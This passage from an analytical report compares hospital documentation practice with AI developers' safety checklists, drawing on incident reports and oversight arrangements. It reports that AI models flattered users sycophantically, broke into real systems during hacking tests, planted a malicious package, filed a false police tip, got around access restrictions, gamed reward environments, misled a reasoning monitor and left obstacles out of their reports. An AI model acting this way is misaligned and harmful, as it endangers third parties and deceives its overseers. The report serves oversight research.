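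The nurses also had more power to act on problems than the AI ethics specialists did. A Tromsø nurse who found a diagnosis too vague could add a sentence and act on it during the same shift. An AI ethics specialist who found a harmful fault usually had to persuade another team to spend time and money on it. The nurses mostly changed the record, while the ethics staff mostly adapted their arguments and sometimes asked for less because they expected a refusal. Comparing versions of a checklist would not detect this, because a specialist who expects a refusal may never write the objection down.

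## Incident reports from AI developers

The interview studies mostly leave companies unnamed, so readers cannot match an account of a weak review to a particular release. Incident reports make this possible. When a fault becomes public, or a company decides to disclose one, the company sometimes explains which checks its staff ran and why they did not prevent the fault. Companies write these reports partly to reassure customers and regulators, but the reports also contain dates, decisions and admissions that rarely appear in a safety framework.

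A check can fail in four ways: the procedure has no item covering the fault, staff skip the item, staff answer it wrongly, or somebody with authority overrules a sound warning. Local adaptation can explain a skipped item or a careless answer, but not the absence of an item that was never written.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model available in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users and flattered them far too readily. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects replies that users reported. When one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT said it was proud of the user for speaking the truth so clearly. OpenAI estimated that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

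OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company required at the time before releasing a new version of a model. Staff ran the new version on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Experienced model designers also talked to it at length, in what OpenAI informally called "vibe checks", to catch problems that automatic tests might miss. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and answers on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests more to track overall progress than to block a launch. Finally, a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compared their ratings, preferences and habits with those of people using the old one.

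The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores used in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a system scores the model's answers and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

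In OpenAI's review, the fixed tests generally looked good and the A/B users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. No deployment test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

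The A/B test was a poor way to settle the disagreement. People may enjoy flattery, at least for the first few conversations, so a high rating could mean either a better model or a more flattering one. In the test, OpenAI also judged the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, a kind of feedback it had just trained the model to attract.

OpenAI watched early use and user feedback for two days after the launch. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, and that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

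The company then changed its release procedure. It promised to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality faults, as grounds for blocking a launch. This would apply even when A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was indirect or came from testers' impressions. The company also began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process, planned an optional early trial for interested users, and promised to describe known limitations when announcing updates, even small ones.

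It is less clear how far OpenAI has applied the new rule. Four former US government technology officials found in the Georgetown brief of July 2025 that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. They also asked who had approved the April update, since OpenAI had not disclosed who did. The best evidence that the new rule works would be a later launch that OpenAI delayed because testers disliked the model's behaviour, even though the model scored well.

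### Whether the GPT-4o check was hollow

OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, already prohibited it. Manufacturers similarly left out part of the British nursing model when they built the English hospitals' software. In both cases, the tool omitted part of the written standard before the people using it could adapt anything.

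The expert testing is harder to classify. OpenAI asked its testers for their opinion, received a warning and launched the update anyway, which resembles a hollow check. But the company described a real decision about whether the testers' doubts should hold back the update, so those doubts at least reached the decision-makers. One overruled warning does not show that warnings never mattered. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and a record of what testers thought of each one and how managers responded would help to show whether the testing had substance. If the testers' doubts had never changed or delayed an update, the testing was probably hollow.

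The tests for hallucination and deception most closely match the pattern Ahlawat and colleagues found with fairness scores, where staff ran a test and recorded the result but no launch depended on it. OpenAI's account gives no sign that these tests could ever block a release, so users had not weakened them. Under the company's new rule, such problems could formally block a launch for the first time.

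The Georgetown brief also points to pressure on OpenAI's safety work. Many safety researchers had left during the previous year. Two weeks before the update, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had sharply cut the time and resources for safety testing. A shortage of staff could explain why nobody had written a sycophancy test. But more time on the existing tests would probably not have helped, since the update did well on them.

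### Unreviewed changes to Grok's instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers users on the social network X, had a different failure three weeks later. The company's procedure required a code review for any change to Grok's system prompt, meaning that somebody else had to examine the change. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt without this review. Grok then began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The Decoder (2025) reported that one person had asked about a picture of a dog and received a long reply about racially motivated killings.

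Users and journalists noticed the replies within hours because they were public and very strange. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI described the change as unauthorised and admitted that someone had "circumvented" its review process. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

Only the added checks could stop another unreviewed change, while publication and monitoring help people notice one after it has taken effect. The incident also shows that the old review could not reliably block a change, because either the software let an employee change the live prompt alone or somebody had a way to override it. VentureBeat pointed out that xAI had not explained who made the change, exactly what it was or how it got through.

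An earlier case is closer to what the nurses did. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone, thinking it would help. xAI removed it after users complained. Babuschkin argued that "the system is working as it should", because users could read the prompt and had caught the error.

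This defence was reasonable about detection, but the same weakness allowed a worse change three months later. When a Tromsø nurse added a sentence to a care plan, her colleagues read it on the next shift and could correct it before it did much harm. The xAI employee's change went straight to the public, and people outside the company had to correct it.

Publishing prompts is also a limited safeguard. Newsday found a newly published instruction for Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. Readers would struggle to predict from that instruction how Grok would answer a question about vaccines. The Decoder later reported that xAI had reversed further prompt changes after Grok gave racist replies. Either the promised checks had failed and nobody had reviewed those changes, or a reviewer had approved them without recognising what they would do.

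### Flagged training environments at Anthropic

Anthropic has published more about its own lapses than the other two companies. In 2024 it committed a small breach of its scaling policy by finishing a round of tests three days late. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes lapses in a lower-level procedure, which the company did not present as breaches of that policy. These lapses are more useful here than the late tests because they involve staff who had to apply a check repeatedly.

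The procedure covered the environments Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. Some have faults that let a model score highly without doing the task. A model that learns to cheat this way may behave badly elsewhere, so automatic monitors flagged suspicious environments and a person had to decide whether each flag was justified.

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. It also found that some training runs had accidentally scored the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The company tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Reviewers had also dismissed some justified flags as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in training too long.

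Anthropic found these problems itself. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month, introduced a common specification and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and restored them only after repairs. The company is now setting stricter rules for when a reviewer may dismiss a flag and trying to make the monitors more accurate.

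The dismissed flags are probably the best example in these reports of users weakening a check. If a monitor often raises false alarms, a busy reviewer has good reason to trust it less and may start to dismiss warnings quickly, even though the written rule hasn't changed. The records would still contain a decision for every flag. Anthropic did not publish how many flags reviewers dismissed or whether the share rose over time, so it is unclear whether the check deteriorated or reviewers made the same mistakes from the beginning. A rising share of dismissals during the busiest months would point to practical drift.

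The company tested what such a check might prevent by training a model on 80 real environments that its monitoring or reviews had identified as open to cheating. In simulations, this model would take harmful actions to get a high score, and it behaved worse than it had before this training and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. This is unusually direct evidence that a check matters, although a model trained only on faulty environments must be worse than one trained on a few of them because flags were dismissed.

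Anthropic also described a warning that changed a decision. In February 2026, staff noticed signs of cheating while training Claude Mythos Preview, discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier point. This was expensive, and nobody outside the company would have known about the problem if training had continued.

### Cybersecurity tests with an open connection

The most serious incidents happened in tests that developers run before release to learn what a model can do. Anthropic regularly gives its models hacking exercises in which they must find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. To measure a model's full ability, the company removes the usual safeguards against misuse. The exercises are therefore safe only if they are cut off from the internet.

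Some of these exercises, built by an outside partner, Irregular, had internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions told Claude that it had none. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. One model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Another, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it.

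Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed the incidents when they happened. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began looking for incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, found three incidents the next day, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it had reached by the time of its report had not detected anything. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) treated the two companies' disclosures together as a sign that developers' test environments might be less secure than they had assumed.

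Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but left out some that also had internet access. Staff came across the omitted runs in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other incident of similar severity.

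Routine sampling would probably not have caught the problem. Before July, Anthropic mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts after the tests had run. The three incidents found in its first search involved only six of the 141,006 runs, so a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of them. Checking the network connection before the tests began would have been far more reliable and much less work.

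Anthropic now requires someone to verify the isolation before every test, and asks its partners to do the same. Instructions must tell the model what it may not do, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than only state that it has no access. A new monitor blocks suspicious actions as they happen, ends the task and alerts a person. Partners should also confirm that an exercise can be solved, because a model that cannot reach its intended target may look for another.

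Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had apparently believed that everything they encountered was part of the simulation. In September it concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Mythos 5 had disregarded strong evidence that the systems were real. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs of reality, the model usually continued until the evidence was unambiguous. The company now described the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness, and admitted that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. Those tests had never included a hacking exercise with conflicting signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution.

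One of Anthropic's newer monitors could repeat the July mistake. It reads a model's written reasoning after a task, and in a trial it missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. A release checklist has a similar weakness if the reviewer relies only on the product team's explanation.

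An early incident report is therefore weak evidence about causes. Anthropic published its July account a week after it began the review, which helped warn others but left little time for analysis. METR has since agreed to investigate all four incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff. Anthropic changed its mind to its own disadvantage, which makes its later account more credible, though that account still comes from the company itself.

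### The false police tip

Another test went wrong because its instructions were incomplete. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out sending a form.

On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic's procedure played no part in stopping it. Police officials did not explain why the tip was marked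 as spam.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Most of it was a delay in detection. According to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026), the review that began in July first concentrated on cybersecurity tests, then looked elsewhere for incidents of similar severity, and only later turned to less serious cases. That order was sensible, but it meant that a model could mislead a police force without anyone at the company knowing for over two months.

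The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude worked around restrictions to reach data or ran commands on an outside server. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents and described their impact as minimal.

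Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Some of those evaluations had used the internet on purpose, to measure how well Claude handled real tasks, so the company gave up useful information. Because the suspension had a condition for lifting it, it worked like a release gate, which is much harder to get round than a longer list of forbidden actions.

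Anthropic will decide for itself when the condition has been met. Its new tools blocked every case in the October report, but their designers already knew about those cases. A better test would use failures the designers had never seen, preferably chosen by someone outside the company. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, welcomed the disclosure but argued that it showed the need for independent verification.

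### Which failures fit adaptation by users

The table sorts the failures by what went wrong with the check. Some incidents appear twice because more than one check failed.

| Failure | Kind | Fits adaptation by users? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy | Missing item | No |
| OpenAI launched despite its testers' unease | Warning overruled | No, managers decided |
| An xAI employee changed Grok's prompt in February 2025 without asking | Item skipped, if review was already required | Yes |
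| Someone bypassed xAI's prompt review in May 2025 | Item skipped | Possibly, but the motive is unknown |
| Anthropic's reviewers dismissed justified flags | Item answered wrongly | Probably |
| Anthropic and Irregular assumed that tests were isolated | Item answered wrongly | No sign of it |
| Anthropic's pre-release tests had no exercise with conflicting signs of reality | Missing item | No |
| Haiku 4.5's instructions did not rule out sending forms | Missing item | No |

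At most three of the eight failures are consistent with users adapting the procedure. Where an item was missing, the procedure's designers had not foreseen the fault, so following the procedure exactly would not have caught it. The usual remedy is to add an item after each incident, which is necessary but does not cover the next unforeseen fault. OpenAI's decision to let testers' impressions block a launch is a broader remedy, because testers can object to problems that nobody has written a test for.

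The isolation failure is the hardest to classify. If no one was responsible for checking the connection, it was a missing item. But the table counts it as a wrong answer because Anthropic's instructions incorrectly stated "no internet access". Each company appears to have relied on the other, much as the teams did in the theory of practical drift. Drift would also require that one of them had once checked the connection and then stopped, and neither company has reported this.

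The OpenAI incident differs from the others because the check partly worked. Experts warned that something seemed wrong, but managers overruled them based on the numbers. A more detailed checklist would not have prevented that decision unless it had also given the experts the power to delay the launch. Most of the AI ethics staff in the interview studies also lacked that power.

Only the dismissed flags look much like a check losing its substance, and even that check still had some effect, since Anthropic removed and repaired many environments. None of the reports describes a checklist that staff completed faithfully for years while it gradually stopped affecting decisions.

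### Failures that nobody reports

The absence of such a case from these reports is weak evidence that such cases are rare. Millions of people can see a sycophantic chatbot or a bizarre reply about South Africa, so the company has to explain it. A checklist that has lost its effect may cause no visible harm for years. If harm follows, the company may trace it to a missing test and never ask whether staff had stopped taking the existing tests seriously.

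Companies also have some choice about how to describe a failure. A missing checklist item is fairly easy to admit, because the company can add it and announce an improvement. An unauthorised change can be blamed on one employee. It is more embarrassing to disclose that reviewers routinely ignored warnings or that managers pressed them to do so. Companies do not always choose the comfortable explanation, since Anthropic disclosed its reviewers' mistakes and OpenAI admitted that it had overruled its testers. But nobody can tell how many similar failures other companies have not disclosed.

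Some failures become public only when an outsider asks about them. Bot Mutiny summarises a report by *The Verge* that Google's Gemini model got into three real companies' websites during a security test in May 2026, and that Google did not disclose this until the *Wall Street Journal* approached it. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had disclosed an incident. A count of published incidents is a poor way to rank developers, because a company that investigates thoroughly and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither.

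The number of successful checks is also missing. OpenAI has not reported how many updates its testers stopped, and xAI has not reported how many bad prompt changes its reviewers caught. Anthropic's decision to discard three days of training is a rare published example of a check that worked. Anthropic also gives a total of 141,006 runs for one kind of test, but Rijo notes that the October report gives no number of incidents, transcripts or affected runs. Three published failures would be alarming in ten releases but much less so in a thousand.

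In September, Anthropic announced it would regularly publish findings about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. Criteria fixed in advance would make it harder to leave out an awkward case. To measure how often the checks work, however, a company would also have to report on its uneventful releases, including the number of launches, the warnings each check produced, and how managers responded.

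## Differences between hospitals and AI companies that change the prediction

AI companies publish so little about their uneventful releases that predictions about their checklists have to rely heavily on evidence from hospitals. That evidence applies only where the two settings are alike. They differ in who adapts the standard, how much the software enforces, how often the work repeats, professional norms, how much of the checking AI does, and which outsiders can observe the work. Some of these differences make checklists more likely to lose their substance at an AI company, and others make it less likely.

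### Who adapts the standard and who sets the deadline

The people best placed to adapt a release checklist may gain from weakening it, whereas the Tromsø nurses mostly gained from making their care plans more useful. When a nurse wrote a vague plan, her own colleagues had to cope with it on the next shift. A product manager who accepts a weak safety test gets the product out on time, and any harm falls mostly on users.

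Hospital managers also adapted the classifications, but those who made NANDA optional in Tromsø had little to gain from worse nursing records. Managers at an AI company are often responsible for both the safety rule and the launch date, so they may benefit from weakening the rule to launch on time.

This combination can also strengthen a check. Most AI ethics staff in the interview studies could not delay a launch, but a senior manager who controls the schedule can. Anthropic's chief executive, for example, announced a six-week delay to the company's next training project. However, a check that depends on a few executives is less stable than a routine that dozens of nurses share, because it can change as soon as the executives' priorities do.

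Checks should therefore stay strict longest where the team that runs them also suffers when a check misses a problem. Engineers who get called at night when a product crashes have a good reason to keep the crash tests strict. They have no comparable reason to be strict when testing whether a model would help someone build a weapon. A company could look for this pattern in its records by comparing how often teams waive each kind of test.

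### Checks that nobody can skip

Nurses could nearly always work around the standard by typing free text, keeping a second record on paper, or choosing an entry that took five clicks over one that took ten. Software at an AI company can make such workarounds impossible.

*PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared library of code that engineers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, built to apply privacy requirements at the point where a program gets access to data. The check runs automatically, so nobody has to remember it or tick a box. AiSeek's summary of the company's figures, *Meta's PrivacyLib runs billions of privacy checks each second* (2026), explains that adding a new requirement to each system separately could previously take months. Each separate version could also implement the rule slightly differently, so a shared library leaves less room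 for local adaptation.

A locked tool works for rules that a program can apply, such as which data a service may read, but not for questions like "Could this feature harm teenagers?" For these, it raises completion rates but may have no other effect.

A release tool that accepts no blanks also hides gaps that could serve as a warning. On the English wards, a project manager could tell from an out-of-date or missing plan that something was wrong. A company could keep this warning sign by offering "not done" as an answer and sending it to someone with the power to delay the launch.

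Software also changes how far a single adaptation spreads. A nurse who stopped updating her plans affected her own patients, but an administrator who relaxes a setting in a release tool may weaken the check for every team. The tool can record who changed the setting and when, whereas no hospital had such a record of nurses' habits. A check enforced by software is therefore less likely to be neglected gradually and more likely to fail suddenly and completely, but the failure is easier to trace if somebody reads the log.

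### Daily cases and rare releases

Hospital ward staff treat similar patients every week, and this repetition allows practical drift. An AI developer releases only a few major models a year, and each differs from the last, so its staff have fewer uneventful repetitions from which to conclude that a step is unnecessary.

Infrequent use also causes problems. Staff who complete a form twice a year never get to know it well, and they can always argue that an old item does not suit the new model. They also get little evidence about whether the check works. Suppose a release gate should stop one release in 20. A working gate would have a 60% chance of stopping none of the first ten, so its record would probably look the same as that of a gate that could not stop any release. Over 100 releases, the chance of stopping none would be below 1%.

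Much of the checking at AI companies happens daily, as staff review code, training environments and small product changes. Meta alone conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, or at least 80 on an average working day. These daily checks resemble ward work, and the best example of apparent drift in the incident reports, Anthropic's dismissed flags, came from one of them. The hospital evidence therefore applies better to routine reviews than to major model releases, although the releases get most of the public attention.

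### Licences and professional identity

Most countries require nurses to hold a licence or registration, which a regulator can withdraw. Nurses therefore have a duty that does not depend on their employer, and when they refuse an unsafe instruction they can give a reason that a manager is likely to understand. Engineers need no such licence to train or release an AI model, so an engineer who objects to a launch has to rely on company policy, a sympathetic executive or a willingness to leave.

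A licence also gives people a reason to use records to protect themselves. Fear of blame led staff at the Ethiopian hospital to leave the signature off their surgical checklist. Fear of losing a licence could likewise encourage nurses to complete a record carefully without improving the care it describes. Licensing AI engineers might therefore lead to more refusals, more defensive paperwork, or both.

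Professional identity probably matters less than the history of the classifications suggests. McCloskey and Bulechek wanted NIC to make nursing visible, so nurses had more reason to care about it than engineers have to care about a release form. But most nurses in the three English hospitals did the minimum, even though their systems used a model written by nurses. The Tromsø nurses valued their plans mainly because the next shift read them.

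At an AI company, the checklist makes the work of the safety and ethics staff visible, which supports their professional identity. The product engineers who have to complete it gain much less. This makes empty answers somewhat more likely, but a company can compensate by giving the engineers something useful from the checklist too, such as test results they need for their own work.

### Meta's automated risk reviews

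None of the nurses in the main studies could use a machine to fill in a care plan or judge whether it was good enough. AI companies can now use machines for both tasks with their safety checklists, and Meta has made the most extensive publicly known use of them.

For years, people at Meta had to approve almost every new feature for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp before its release. They assessed whether it could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading content. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported, based on internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these risk assessments.

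Under the plan, a product team completes a questionnaire about its project. In most cases it then receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies the areas of risk and the requirements for dealing with them. The team itself verifies that it has met those requirements before launching. People still review some projects, including those with new risks and those where the team wants more advice, but human review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to ask for it.

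Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and audited the automated decisions. According to the documents, Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Both could be true, since a change in a sensitive area, such as to a button in a teenager's account, may carry little risk. Much therefore depends on who decides that a project is low-risk, and the plan gave product teams a large part in that decision.

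Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not evaluate them mainly on privacy. Their evaluations do take into account how quickly they launch products. Krieger said that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks", which is close to a description of hollowing out. eMarketer's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* adds that privacy teams might lose authority over decisions to delay launches. If they did, Meta would have removed both the outside reader of the form and the person who could act on it.

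Supporters of automation also had reasonable arguments. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, said it could help people with limited time by reducing duplicated work, but that the systems needed human checks. An automated system at least applies the same questions to every form, whereas a tired reviewer with hundreds of similar forms may approve them without much thought.

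By March 2026 Meta had expanded its privacy review to cover safety and security. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, explains that AI now fills in parts of the key documents in advance, finds the relevant requirements and scans proposals for problems. Protti wants manual work to be "the fallback — not the default". In most cases AI does the first review, and experts then check its accuracy and concentrate on new or serious issues.

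AI ethics staff at other companies complained that they saw products too late to change them. Part of Meta's programme is meant to avoid this by finding problems while engineers are still writing the code. If it succeeds, its warnings could have more effect than a better review the week before launch.

Protti describes the outcomes as "dramatically better" but gives no figures, so the claim is about as informative as a hospital's 98% completion rate. The most useful figures would be how often the experts overturned the AI's decision, how often a decision changed a product, and how many problems appeared after launch in projects that no person had reviewed.

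Meta's change was a redesign by senior management, not local adaptation, but it gives teams new opportunities to adapt how they answer the questionnaire. A team that learns which answers lead to extra requirements may start to describe its projects differently, perhaps without intending to deceive. An engineer in a hurry may also accept pre-filled answers, much as some English nurses printed standard plans "with no thought". If AI both drafts the description and judges it, a single misunderstanding could affect both stages.

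Meta could test for this by having people review a random sample of finished projects without seeing the questionnaire or the AI's decision. If the reviewers regularly found risks that the questionnaire had missed, Meta would know that its fast process was losing substance.

### AI-written code and the people who review it

AI also adds to the work that people have to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer completed. The company reached the goal after ten months, by which time AI had written about 90% of the changes.

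The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company filled most of the gap with automated review.

| Share of code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
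| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The share of human-reviewed changes with a written comment fell from about 44% to 31%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. This resembles the surgical teams that ticked an item without saying it aloud, although a reviewer can also approve a simple change silently after reading it carefully.

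The number of changes seems to be a better explanation than reviewers trusting AI too much. After adjustment for author, date and size, changes written with AI were as likely as others to get a human review, and they drew about 9% more comments. If volume is the cause, reminding reviewers to be more careful would achieve little, because they are already careful but lack time.

The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise. This is some evidence that the lost reviews had not been preventing many serious faults, or that automated reviews caught those faults just as well. He and colleagues warn that counting reversals misses many defects, incidents and maintenance problems, and conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. A safety fault that appears once in a million conversations would probably not lead anyone to reverse a change within weeks.

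The company sells customer-support software and is not a frontier AI developer, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere, but other AI companies probably face the same pressure. Anthropic, for example, began producing training environments faster than its reviewers could vet them. Hospital wards were busy too, but the number of patients per nurse did not double within a year.

This is one of the strongest reasons to expect worse results at AI companies than in hospitals. However, the warning signs are easy to measure. He and colleagues suggest setting targets for how many code changes people review and how thoroughly, deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and tracking which code people no longer look at. The company measured success by completed pull requests, which did not show the change in reviewing.

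### AI agents that complete the checks

An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, can run the tests on a release checklist and write up the results. This saves time but makes the checklist depend on the agent reporting what went wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, the company's newest models failed to mention obstacles to their work more often than the previous model did.

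On a release checklist, such an omission could be serious. Suppose an agent has to run ten safety tests but cannot open the file of prompts for one of them. If its summary describes the other nine results and doesn't mention the test it couldn't run, a manager may read it as a full pass. Tromsø staff at least warned the next reader by putting a question mark after an uncertain diagnosis.

Automatic tests are fairly simple to protect. The testing software, not the agent, should record which tests started and finished, and the gate should treat a missing result as a failure. Questions that call for judgement are harder to protect, because an agent can write a fluent paragraph about possible harms for any product. Readers could no longer treat the length or polish of an answer as a sign that anybody had thought about it.

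AI can also review more material than people can. When Anthropic searched for further incidents in its cybersecurity tests, it used Claude to review millions of transcripts. AI review helps a company most when it covers material that no person would have read, and is riskiest when it replaces the only human reviewer.

### Legal duties

Accreditors required care plans, but nurses wrote few of them, so a legal duty to keep a safety procedure does not guarantee that anyone will use it. The duty may still determine which parts of the procedure a company thinks it can remove.

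Current and former employees told Allyn and Bond that Meta had to review its products for privacy under an agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission, which has supervised the company's handling of personal data since 2012. The agreement helped keep a review in place for more than a decade, but it evidently did not stop Meta from planning to automate most of it. According to an internal announcement, Meta's headquarters in Ireland would still make decisions about products and user data in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act imposes stricter duties on large platforms. The same company could therefore involve people more in its reviews in one jurisdiction than in another.

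California's Senate Bill 53 applies more directly to frontier models. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to publish or follow its safety framework. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are also expected to write and follow a safety framework. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

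These duties make an open breach more expensive, because breaking a published promise can now bring a legal penalty as well as damage a company's reputation. They also give a company a reason to promise less, since it writes the framework that the law then holds it to. Anthropic's separate document for California is much less detailed, which is consistent with this incentive. A penalty of $1 million is probably smaller than the cost of delaying a major model, so the duties' effect depends heavily on how a regulator or court interprets an ambiguous promise.

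Enforcers could avoid the symbolic compliance that Edelman described by asking for the test logs and the names of the people who approved a release. They would then be checking whether the procedure affects decisions, which no nursing accreditor seems to have done.

Governments have also relied on agreements with companies. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, June 2026) reported that Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to submit its AI for federal review. Such agreements can start quickly, but a company can decline to join if it finds the review inconvenient.

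### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught incidents like the one in which OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's systems, because that incident arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and norms as on the model. An evaluator who receives only the model cannot find out whether the company's release checklist works.

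Embedded evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access". METR will publish the results. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions of the team's six members, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

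An evaluator with an employee's access could go well beyond the nursing studies by following one release from the first test to the final signature and asking staff what would have happened if they had answered "no". Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists similar tasks, such as following deployment decisions and verifying that the company keeps its safety commitments.

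In that second partnership, Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it, even though Anthropic believes evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. With that much at stake, Accenture has a reason to keep its client satisfied, even if its staff are scrupulous.

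OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four organisations, on narrower terms than Altman had promised. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access", and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the arrangements for all four in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

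| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Internal tests for behaviour such as deception, over six weeks | It may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Apollo Research | Whether models undermine their developers' controls, over four months | It needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence to publish what employees say |
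| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

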